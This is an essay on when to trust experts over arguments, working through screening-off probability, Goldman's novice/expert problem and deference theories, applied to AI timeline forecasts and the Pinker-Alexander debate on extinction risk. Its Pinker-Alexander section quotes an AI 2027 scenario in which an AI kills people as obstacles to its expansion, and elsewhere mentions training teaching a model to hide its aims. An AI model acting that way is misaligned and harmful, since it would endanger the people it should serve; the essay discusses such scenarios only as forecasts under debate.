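He imagined a listener called Arthur and four speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur gives Barry's claim a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie then make surprising claims about physics, and each offers the best explanation he can. David's is detailed and has references, while Ernie's depends on several leaps of faith, so Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

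In Yudkowsky's example, Arthur now asks all four for what they left out. Barry and Charles produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. If Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry should keep at most a slight advantage over Charles, but David should keep a large one over Ernie. A speaker's reputation adds little for someone who fully understands the arguments, but someone who knows only the reputation can still learn a lot from the arguments.

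### Why the equation follows from the causal chain

Yudkowsky explained this difference with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

truth of the claim → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists, which in turn is a sign that the claim is true. But in this diagram the truth affects the expert only through the argument. Once Arthur knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief tells him nothing more:

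P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

In probability theory, the argument *screens off* the expert's belief. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery sidewalk a 9% chance. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should give it a 90% chance, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate.

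To derive the equation, write A for "the argument is good" and E for "the expert believes the claim". The diagram implies that if the argument is good, the expert believes the claim with the same probability, P(E | A), whether or not it is true. Bayes' theorem then gives

Let A be the argument for a claim and E an expert's opinion on that claim. If E is equally likely whether the claim is true or false once A is known, then P(true | A, E) = P(true) P(A | true) P(E | A) / [P(true) P(A | true) P(E | A) + P(false) P(A | false) P(E | A)]. P(E | A) cancels, so under this assumption the expert's opinion doesn't change the probability that the claim is true, whatever the expert's standing.

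The factor P(E | A) appears in every term, so it cancels and leaves P(true | A). The expert resembles Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, except that she reflects an argument instead of another person.

A sign that there is good evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim itself. Suppose John has seen a card from an ordinary pack, and we learn only that it is black. This makes it more likely that he has seen the ace of spades, and so has evidence that the card is an ace. But it doesn't make the card more likely to be an ace, because the chance is 1 in 13 both among black cards and in the whole pack. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* discusses this case and gives a condition that rules out such exceptions: once we know whether the good evidence exists, the sign of it must not count against the claim. The card example fails this test, because if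 the card isn't the ace of spades, being black makes it less likely to be an ace (1 in 25 instead of 3 in 51). Yudkowsky's diagram passes, because once we know whether the good evidence exists, the expert's belief makes no difference to how likely the claim is. This feature of the diagram makes an expert's opinion informative to someone who hasn't heard the argument, but redundant to someone who has understood it.

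Yudkowsky concluded that an expert's standing still matters somewhat once the argument is known. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and she keeps that advantage even after we hear the evidence she did consider. Judging how strong an inference is may also require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would therefore believe a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more readily from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on it, than from himself. But he thought a better argument could easily outweigh this advantage, and noted that he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

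### What if the reader misjudges the argument?

A reader of *Argument Screens Off Authority* described a high-school student who checks every step of a proof and finds nothing wrong. A mathematician then glances at it and says it is invalid. The student has the whole argument in front of him, yet most people would believe the mathematician.

Yudkowsky's equation does not apply to the student, because he knows only his own verdict on the proof, not the proof's quality. The diagram needs another arrow, from the argument's quality to the reader's verdict. The expert's verdict is then useful in the way a second thermometer reading is, unless the reader's own verdict is perfectly reliable.

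Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the argument for it has an 80% chance of being sound if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. An argument is "sound" here if its reasoning holds up, which makes the claim likely but not certain. The expert is right 90% of the time about whether such arguments are sound, the reader is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reader judges this argument sound, and the expert judges it unsound.

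Out of 1,000 such claims, 500 would have sound arguments and 500 unsound ones. The reader would accept and the expert reject 30 of the sound arguments (0.6 × 0.1 × 500), and 24 of those claims would be true. They would disagree in the same way about 180 of the unsound arguments (0.4 × 0.9 × 500), and 36 of those claims would be true. In total, 60 of the 210 claims they disagreed about would be true, or 29%. If the reader knew only that the expert had rejected the argument, the probability that the claim was true would be 26%, so reading the argument raises it by three points.

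A reader who is certain that the argument is sound should give the claim an 80% probability, whatever the expert says about the argument. The table shows the intermediate cases, with the expert's accuracy fixed at 90%.

| Reader's accuracy | Both find the argument sound | Only the reader finds it sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 74% | 26% |
| 60% | 76% | 29% |
| 80% | 78% | 38% |
| 90% | 79% | 50% |
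| 99% | 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The expert's standing gradually matters less as the reader's judgement improves, but it still matters a good deal when the two are equally accurate. The reader's judgement is measured by actual accuracy with arguments of this kind, so a reader who feels certain but is right 60% of the time belongs in the second row. The expert's standing is also measured by accuracy. One commenter distinguished a surgeon's professional memberships from her success rate at a particular operation, and the 90% in this example is a success rate.

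The result also depends on the assumption that the expert's and the reader's errors are independent. If the expert misjudges only arguments so difficult that the reader misjudges them too, then the reader is wrong whenever they disagree, and the chance that the claim is true falls to 20%.

*Against Modesty's Bailey* quotes a story in which someone asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't moving his AI timeline at all towards those of "all the smart people" who expected AI later, a view he associated with Open Philanthropy and the year 2050. Yudkowsky replied that he did not consider those people his epistemic peers, meaning people with equally good evidence and judgement on the question. If he is right about that, he can consistently ignore their opinions. But the screening-off equation can't show that he is right, because it doesn't address who judges arguments well.

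### What the stated argument leaves out

People can go wrong because they lack information or because they handle it badly, a distinction that Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, draws at the outset. Even a reader who never mishandles an argument may know less than the expert. The diagram then needs a second route from the truth to the expert:

truth → other evidence → expert's belief

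An expert's opinion can still matter to a reader who knows her stated argument, because she may have reasons she hasn't stated. Suppose a reader is certain that the argument in the worked example is sound, and so gives the claim a probability of 80%. The expert agrees that the argument is sound but still rejects the claim, for a reason she has not explained. If she would do this with probability 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false, the odds on the claim fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, and the reader should lower its probability to 44%. This is consistent with the 80% in the table, because there the expert offered only her verdict on the argument.

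This situation is common. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another complained that "argument goodness" in Yudkowsky's diagram conflated the arguments the expert had heard with the one she passed on.

An expert may also leave out counterarguments. In the 2000s, some writers argued for a fast take-off, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. Garfinkel later said in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that high confidence in this view would have been unreasonable then, since its advocates had not addressed many possible replies. When other people published arguments for a slower take-off, several readers became much more sympathetic to that view. A reader in 2005 could have checked every step of the published case for a fast take-off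 and still missed those replies, and an expert's opinion would have helped only if the expert had already thought of them.

Practised judgement is harder to classify, because the expert may be unable to say what she is responding to. A commenter pointed out that mathematicians are often sure of a result long before they can sketch a proof, and that this skill comes from doing mathematics rather than reading about it. The expert's belief can then depend on the truth through patterns she has learned to recognise, which the stated argument leaves out. Whether she has learned such patterns depends on the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein described, so a machine-learning researcher's unexplained hunch about her next training run deserves more weight than one about 2060.

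Sometimes there is too much evidence for one person to check. In a comment, Yudkowsky gave global warming as a case where his own advice fails, because so many observations bear on it that readers would do better to decide which authority to trust. The probability of catastrophe from AI seems different, because one person can read the main arguments in a week, and the difficulty is judging how much they prove.

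### Who chose the arguments?

A reader can judge an argument correctly and still be misled by it if someone chose it for its effect. Suppose ten arguments bear on a claim, each sound with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others. A reader who is 50% confident in the claim, picks one argument at random and finds it sound should become 80% confident. But if a campaigner searched all ten for a sound one to show her, she should become only 53% confident. Even if the claim is false, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is sound.

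An expert who has read all ten arguments can judge the claim much better. If she found only three of them sound, she should put the claim's probability at about 0.4%. A reader who has seen one of those three has judged that argument correctly but would still be wise to ask the expert.

The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the campaigner's aims to the argument the reader hears, because those aims make the argument weaker evidence than it looks. It also needs a path from the truth, through the arguments she never hears, to the expert's belief, and this path restores some of the expert's authority. Real arguments about AI overlap, so a tenth argument adds less than the first and the effect is smaller than in this example. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point by comparing an argument to one term in a very long sum. If we don't know why someone showed us that term, we can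 infer almost nothing about the total from it.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a forum post, asks people to say whose forecasts they are repeating. A commenter warned that technical reasons for a timeline have usually passed through "strong filters" before they reach us. The speaker may have left out counterarguments, and whatever led the listener to that speaker may also have affected which reasons she heard. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The commenter also suspected that people who think they are responding to technical reasons are often using them as an excuse to defer. A listener could test herself by imagining the same reasons coming from a stranger. If they would hardly have changed her view, she was mostly relying on the speaker.

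### Did Yudkowsky assume what he set out to prove?

One commenter liked Yudkowsky's conclusion but found no support for it in the essay. The commenter said that rearranging some words would produce an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. Yudkowsky's version works only if evidence causes experts' beliefs, which seemed to the commenter to be the point in dispute.

The commenter is right about the mathematics. Suppose experts sense the truth directly and then compose arguments to match:

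truth → expert's belief → quality of the argument

The same algebra now gives P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | expert), so a reader who knew the expert's opinion would learn nothing more from her reasons about whether the claim is true. The equation doesn't show which diagram is correct, and the reversed one fits some experts. For example, when a mathematician who is already sure of a theorem writes a rough justification for a lay audience, its quality may depend more on her patience than on whether the theorem is true.

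Another commenter argued for Yudkowsky's direction on the grounds that we often see evidence change experts' beliefs but never see their beliefs change the evidence. This is an observation about the world, so it provides the support that the first commenter found missing. It also means that the diagram may fit some groups of experts better than others. AI researchers gave earlier dates after ChatGPT came out, as we would expect if Yudkowsky's arrow is right. But participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed their estimates of extinction risk after four months of argument, which suggests that those estimates did not depend much on the arguments they exchanged.

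Philosophers have debated a version of the reversed view that concerns one's own judgement. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines the thesis that once a rational person has judged a claim on some evidence, her judgement replaces that evidence. Under this thesis, she can treat her judgement as a sign of the truth, as other people might, without counting the same evidence twice. Weatherson notes that the opposite thesis, that evidence screens off judgements, also avoids double counting.

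He rejects the thesis that judgements replace evidence. In one of his examples, nine experts assure a man that a claim is true, and the man agrees, although he knows his own judgements on such matters are usually wrong. If his judgement replaced the experts' testimony, he would now have to doubt the claim *because he believes it*. It seems much more sensible for him to keep relying on the experts.

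Weatherson also mentions an analogy in favour of the thesis. Detectives look for fingerprints to establish that a suspect was at the scene, and once they know she was there, the fingerprints add nothing. Perhaps we likewise gather evidence to reach a judgement, and can then set the evidence aside. But the analogy seems to favour Yudkowsky, because the suspect's presence comes between her guilt and her fingerprints, just as evidence comes between the truth and a judgement.

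Data can show whether one fact screens off another. Weatherson cites polls from the 2008 US presidential election, in which people in Massachusetts were much more likely than people in Alabama to vote for Barack Obama. But voters who supported abortion rights chose him at about the same rate in both states, so once a voter's view on abortion was known, their state was irrelevant to predicting their vote. Researchers could test Yudkowsky's equation similarly by having judges grade the written reasons for AI forecasts without knowing who wrote them. If recognised experts' forecasts came true more often than others with the same grade, the experts' standing would carry information that the judges had not found in the reasons.

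### A company researcher who has seen more than the public

Suppose a researcher at an AI company says that progress is faster than published data show. A reader who knows every published argument still can't treat her opinion as redundant, because it may depend on results from models the company hasn't released. Her financial interests affect how far to trust her, but even if she had none, the reader would still lack the evidence she may have seen.

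What she has seen may show less than she thinks, though. Companies test models before releasing them, so their staff are always somewhat ahead of the public, even when progress isn't speeding up. In May 2026 the record for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was about 3.1 hours. If this record doubles every seven months and the company's best internal model is six months ahead of anything public, that model's horizon should be about 5.6 hours without any acceleration. An outsider could have predicted that figure by extending the public trend, whereas a horizon of ten hours would be evidence of faster progress.

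When a researcher says that progress has sped up, a listener can't tell from her statement alone whether it has or her company is merely ahead. Suppose the listener gives a 20% chance that progress has sped up. If the researcher would say so with probability 0.8 when it has, and 0.4 when her company is merely ahead, the listener should raise that estimate to 33%. To move the listener much further, the researcher would have to make parts of her claim public.

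The new model's abilities are the easiest part to check. The company could publish the model's scores, or let an outside group test it before release without revealing how the company built it. The outside group should choose the tasks, since the company could otherwise report only the tests on which its model looks best. Readers would still be relying on someone's word, but the evaluator would have less at stake than the company.

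However, one high score can't show that progress is *faster*. To show that, the company would need to publish dated scores for a series of its internal models on the same tasks, so that anyone could compare their rate of improvement with that of public models. If the company claims instead that AI has sped up its own research, outsiders also don't know what the staff would have achieved without it. To measure this, the company could assign projects at random to teams with and without the new model and publish the difference in results.

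The cause of the improvement is much harder to disclose, because a new training method may be a trade secret or dangerous to publish. Outsiders can confirm that a model is better without knowing the method, but they need some idea of it to judge whether the gains will continue. The researcher's opinion on that question therefore retains some authority, and her listeners can't replace it with their own reading of the evidence.

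She may also predict that AI will automate most research by 2028. That prediction depends on further premises, such as how long the trend will last and which parts of research are hardest to automate. She can state those premises without revealing any secrets, and others can assess them. Having seen one unreleased model gives her only a small advantage here, so most of her authority on the date should disappear once she has explained her reasoning.

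If she can't publish her results, she can still make a prediction that outsiders can check soon, for example that a public model will complete ten-hour tasks within a year. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalled a less useful version of this from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI was about to reach some threshold, and when the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. A couple of those people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The commenter wrote that Hassabis was right about a year later, but had forgotten what the threshold was. Hassabis may have known something outsiders didn't, or he may have guessed correctly by luck. A written record of his predictions, including the failed ones, would have helped people decide how much to trust the next one.

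## Can a non-expert judge the arguments?

Even a reader with access to every published argument may lack the skill to judge them. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's trust in an expert is therefore blind, but that she can still gain knowledge by trusting the expert. Goldman, however, took "blind" to imply a more sceptical argument.

- Premise 1: A layperson cannot assess an expert's reasons for a claim.
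- Premise 2: She can rationally trust the expert only if she can assess those reasons.
- Conclusion: She cannot rationally trust the expert.

Goldman rejected Premise 2 because a person can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. He imagined a driver sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. She opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. This gives her an excellent reason to stop believing the descriptions, even though she has learned nothing about the cars. Jurors assess witnesses similarly, by finding out whether each was at the scene and how well each can see.

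Evidence of this kind matters most when experts disagree. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what people tell us unless we have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this principle doesn't help a listener when two experts contradict each other, because she can't accept both claims.

### What a novice can check

Goldman divided the statements in an expert's argument into *esoteric* ones, which a novice can't verify herself, and *exoteric* ones, which she can. "Training a model to please its users will teach it to hide its aims" is esoteric for most people. "The author predicted in 2019 that this would happen by 2024" is exoteric, because anyone can look it up. A statement can also change from esoteric to exoteric. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain day next year, but when the day comes she can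 see whether it happens.

An argument gives a novice *direct* justification for its conclusion if she has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support it. She usually lacks such reasons when the premises are esoteric, so Goldman described an *indirect* kind of justification. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of her opponent's evidence, and he offers none to hers. A novice who can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound may still infer that the first expert knows the subject better, since that would explain the pattern.

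Goldman warned that this inference is delicate. A novice may also go by how quickly and smoothly each expert answers, and polish can make skilled debaters or well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. If a polished speaker appears to win 80% of his debates whether he is right or wrong, his victories have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence that he is right. A written exchange makes quickness less important and gives the novice time to check whether each reply addresses the objection or changes the subject.

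### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has argued that most people are right not to let clever arguments persuade them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalled reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him. Then the rebuttals did too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, for several more rounds.

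Reading other cranks finally helped Alexander. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories were incompatible. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to believe the archaeology professors.

Alexander argued that in some fields, a false argument sounds just as convincing to an outsider as a true one. In those fields, the fact that an argument convinces her is no evidence that it is true, so she should keep the opinion she started with. He applied this only to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knew little about, and still trusted his own reasoning in most cases. He was also glad that some people lack this caution, because they are the ones who discover that an accepted view is wrong.

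The second premise is sound, since it describes a likelihood ratio of 1. The first is seldom exactly true. If true arguments convince a reader 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise her probability from 10% to 14%. She therefore has good reason to change her mind slowly, but not to dismiss the argument altogether.

Readers of the essay also thought Alexander had underestimated what outsiders can do. One reader, celandine13, became less confused about AI by reading papers and textbooks and talking to friends who did AI research. She added that nobody needs to be a fitness expert to catch arithmetic errors in a fitness book. Chris Hallquist had found that if he kept reading replies and counter-replies, as in the dispute over evolution, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander answered that evolution was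 a special case, because experts rebut creationists point by point, while historians rarely answer people like Velikovsky.

As with evolution, people who disagree about the danger of AI constantly answer one another. But Alexander could rely on archaeology professors, while no comparable profession has a settled view on AI. The advice to keep one's original opinion is less useful when that opinion came from a film or the first article the reader saw.

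His experience with the cranks suggests a way for readers to test themselves. Someone who finds five incompatible theories convincing has been convinced by at least four false ones. A non-expert could read the best case for human-level AI by 2030 and the best case that it won't arrive before 2060. If each seems conclusive while she is reading it, her sense of being convinced is a poor guide to AI timelines.

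### "No Trespassing!"

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that judging experts, like judging their arguments, takes expertise. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts: how they perform in argument, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to assess them rate them, what interests they have, and how accurate they have been. Levy accepts that these are signs of a reliable expert and that people use them, but he denies that novices can use them well enough to settle the disputes in which they most need help.

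He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A novice can more easily look up whether experts agree, but agreement is strong evidence only if the experts are sufficiently independent. People who deny climate change, for example, accuse climate scientists of "groupthink". To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field *ought* to rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, since a biologist rightly accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. The right amount varies between fields and even within them, so judging it requires knowledge of the field.

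Levy compares novices who make such judgements to scientists who make confident claims about a field outside their own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. In his view, people really use Goldman's criteria to extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones. This works if they already trust the right sources, but fails if they trust the wrong ones or don't know whom to trust. He recommends that we stop trying to solve the problem and instead help people place their trust better.

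Levy's argument therefore depends on two premises. The first is that Goldman's criteria help a novice only if she can apply them reliably without already trusting the right people. The second is that applying them reliably in a real dispute takes expertise she doesn't have. The best reply challenges the second premise, which is too broad. Some checks, such as checking arithmetic, don't depend on whom a novice trusts. Levy also concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, since the judge can build on what the rivals agree about. A novice can learn something about a dispute without trespassing, for example that one side misquoted the other or that a prediction failed, even if this doesn't settle it.

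His alternative is also harder to apply to AI than to climate change. Promoting trust in climate science means directing people to an established field with a known consensus. People who forecast AI disagree widely, so a non-expert who wants to trust the right people must still work out who they are.

### How far can a reader check a timeline?

A simple timeline argument based on METR's time horizons makes a good test case. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which means the model completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Suppose a writer adds that horizons double at a steady rate, and concludes that AI will soon be able to do a month's work, or about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year).

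A careful reader can check the arithmetic. Three doublings of 16 hours give 128 hours and a fourth gives 256, so the model's successors would reach 167 hours during the fourth. More precisely, it would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings.

She can also check which trend the writer chose. METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days from models released since 2024, and 196 days from its full series since 2019. Other groups later estimated about four months. The table shows how long it would take to reach 167 hours at each rate. The last column starts from the same model's horizon at 80% reliability, which was 3.1 hours, so reaching 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings.

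| Doubling time | From 16 hours (50% reliability) | From 3.1 hours (80% reliability) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 37 months |

Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic revealed the model, the dates range from February 2027 to May 2029. A reader who knows nothing about AI can see that the writer's choices of trend and reliability shift the date by more than two years, and that "able to do a month's work" is a generous description of a system that fails half the time.

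With a little more effort, she could find two complications in METR's publications. The 89-day doubling time predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer. The figure of "16 hours or more" is also a lower bound. If the real figure were 24 hours, the model's successors would need 0.6 fewer doublings to reach a one-month horizon and would get there two to four months sooner.

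Other questions require expertise. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said its figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. An outsider can read those warnings but would need to know the tasks and the statistical method to estimate how large the error might be.

It is harder still to judge whether the tasks resemble real work. Anyone can see that a month-long project usually involves colleagues, instructions that change halfway through, and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks. Judging whether these differences would delay AI by months or by a decade takes experience with both the software and the AI systems. Whether the trend will last depends on investment, computing power and how many good research ideas remain.

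The reader can still conclude that if the trend continues and the measurements are about right, AI will become able to complete half of month-long software tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. She can then ask experts whether each condition holds, which is a narrower question than when AI will surpass people.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the average person now has an exceptionally hard time following AI, because some smart people take the risk of extinction seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. In autumn 2026, Alexander and Steven Pinker argued about this risk in public. Alexander believes there is a substantial chance that AI will wipe out humanity, while Pinker thinks most such scenarios are preposterous. Neither is an AI researcher, so a novice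 can't decide who is right by comparing their credentials.

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objecting that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport that rewards "zingers and gotchas". Goldman's warning about polish is similar. Pinker was willing to defend his ideas, but thought that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than about who persuades an audience. Alexander replied with a letter of his own, in which he agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and joked that he had proposed one because California law forbids duels.

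#### Arguments

Alexander began with Pinker's objection that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can't know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He said his argument needed nothing more complicated. A novice can see that it does, because a series can improve forever without passing a given level. Scores of 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each halving the distance to 100, never reach it. Alexander partly fills this gap. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no compelling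 argument that it will do so just below human ability. That is a fair answer to anyone who is sure AI will stay below human ability, but it doesn't establish when AI will exceed it.

Alexander also defended the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. A novice could look up that figure, but she would need help to judge whether the factor extends to abilities that the benchmarks omit. Alexander's other defence is easier to follow. In a 2017 parody, Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than humans, since size has many dimensions and a snake may be longer than a person but not as tall. Yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Likewise, one system can be clearly more intelligent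 than another when the gap is large, even if the comparison is vague in close cases.

These replies are effective against the claim that intelligence is too vague a notion to extrapolate, but they don't address Pinker's point about observation and experiment. A system much cleverer than any biologist might still have to wait for cells to grow. How much such delays would protect us is an esoteric question, and it matters to anyone worried that AI could overwhelm humanity quickly.

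Pinker also argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家*. A novice can test this against *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario that Alexander helped to write. Pinker's rejoinder of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), quotes a passage in which the AI kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. To do that, the AI needs a goal that people obstruct and no overriding concern for them, but it doesn't need to enjoy power. Whether training would produce such a system is a question for specialists.

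#### Records

Much of Alexander's letter concerns Pinker's past predictions. He says that Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still fail at problems as simple as adding one trophy to two, and that GPT-4 then solved them. He also quotes Pinker's 2023 remark about AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and presents both as signs that Pinker repeatedly thought further progress implausible. The 2023 remark is weak evidence of that, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady improvement.

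Two other sources help a novice check the general charge. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who took part in the 2022 discussions, wrote that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Aaronson had taken the other side, so he is not neutral. Pinker's own admission, reported by IT之家, is better evidence. He concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

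This is a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's doubts about future AI abilities, but a much weaker reason to dismiss his view that capable AI would not try to kill us, since nobody has a track record on that question.

In his rejoinder to Alexander, Pinker noted that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the "modal (most likely) year", and that 2027 was about six weeks away. A novice can tell from Pinker's own article that 2027 isn't the scenario's date for extinction, though a hasty reader might think Alexander expected the world to end by the close of that year. The passage Pinker quotes puts the killings in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027.

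#### Standing

Some of the exchange is about who deserves a hearing, which does not help a novice estimate the danger from AI. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined him squirming on stage as he tried to reconcile it with his status as a leading public intellectual. Pinker praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity.

Alexander complained that Pinker had made or promoted personal attacks, such as suggesting that people fear AI because they are male or can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker was puzzled and answered that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, but he had not always kept the two apart. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced, he wrote that the people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of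 the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

The remark about membership is an appeal to standing, but the remark about the habit contains an argument. Pinker complained that these people build long chains of reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. A novice can work out how much that should matter. If a conclusion requires five assumptions, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8⁵, or 33%. That is the top of the range Pinker attributes to Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. To reach a negligible figure, Pinker would have to show that the assumptions are much less likely than 80%, or that there are many more of them.

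Pinker has also mocked putting numbers on such risks. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes his description of Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points" and sides with him on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection supports the joke, but Pinker is also judging probability when he calls the scenarios preposterous.

Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. IT之家's account of their positions broadly supports this. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. A novice who can't decide between them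 about extinction could still support independent oversight, which would help with the dangers Pinker accepts. An agreement to slow development is harder to assess without deciding whether Alexander's 20% estimate is close to right.

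## Should a non-expert defer or form an independent view?

A reader who can't tell from the arguments when AI will surpass people could adopt the forecast of someone who knows more. She would then have to decide whether to set aside her own reasons for expecting a different date or keep weighing them against the expert's opinion.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that when a non-expert takes someone as an authority, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. Zagzebski adapted this view, known as preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The non-expert is justified in deferring this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to figure it out herself.

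A non-expert who defers in this way doesn't have to forget her own reasons, only set them aside. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that he is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither fact enters into his decision. Arnon Keren, who also defends preemption, holds that an authority can give listeners a *duty* to believe in this way. Zagzebski avoids the word "duty" but doesn't think the difference is serious.

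### Does overruling an expert make a reader less accurate?

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. Suppose an expert answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reader answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 48 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 44, where the expert is right 32 times and the reader 12 times. A reader who always sides with the expert gets 80 right. If she overrules him in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen at random, she loses 8 correct answers and gains 3, which leaves her with 75.

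*Experts and Peer Disagreement*, by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, describes experiments that Zagzebski cites in support of her view. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey replies that this shows at most that the reader should always give the expert's answer. The reader could do that by treating his opinion as strong enough to outweigh her other evidence, without excluding that evidence. She could also do better than the rats by deferring except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful. Suppose she is unusually confident in 4 of the 44 disagreements, and is right in 3 of those 4. If she overrules the expert only in those 4, she gets 82 answers right.

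Raz assumed that the reader has no other relevant information, but people often know which of their opinions are well founded, though they can overestimate this ability. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the expert helps only if the reader is right more than half the times she does it.

### Weighing the expert's opinion with everything else

On the total-evidence view, an expert's opinion may count heavily, but the listener weighs it with everything else she knows. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists Lackey, Dougherty, Jäger and Dormandy as defenders of this view.

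The choice between preemption and weighing matters more when the reader needs a probability, as she does for AI timelines. In the example, the expert is right on 86% of the questions where the reader agrees with him (48 of 56), but on only 73% of those where she disagrees. A reader who excluded her own opinion would be 80% confident in both cases. Weighing still leads to complete deference if the expert has already taken account of everything the reader knows, because her opinion then adds nothing and 80% is correct in both cases.

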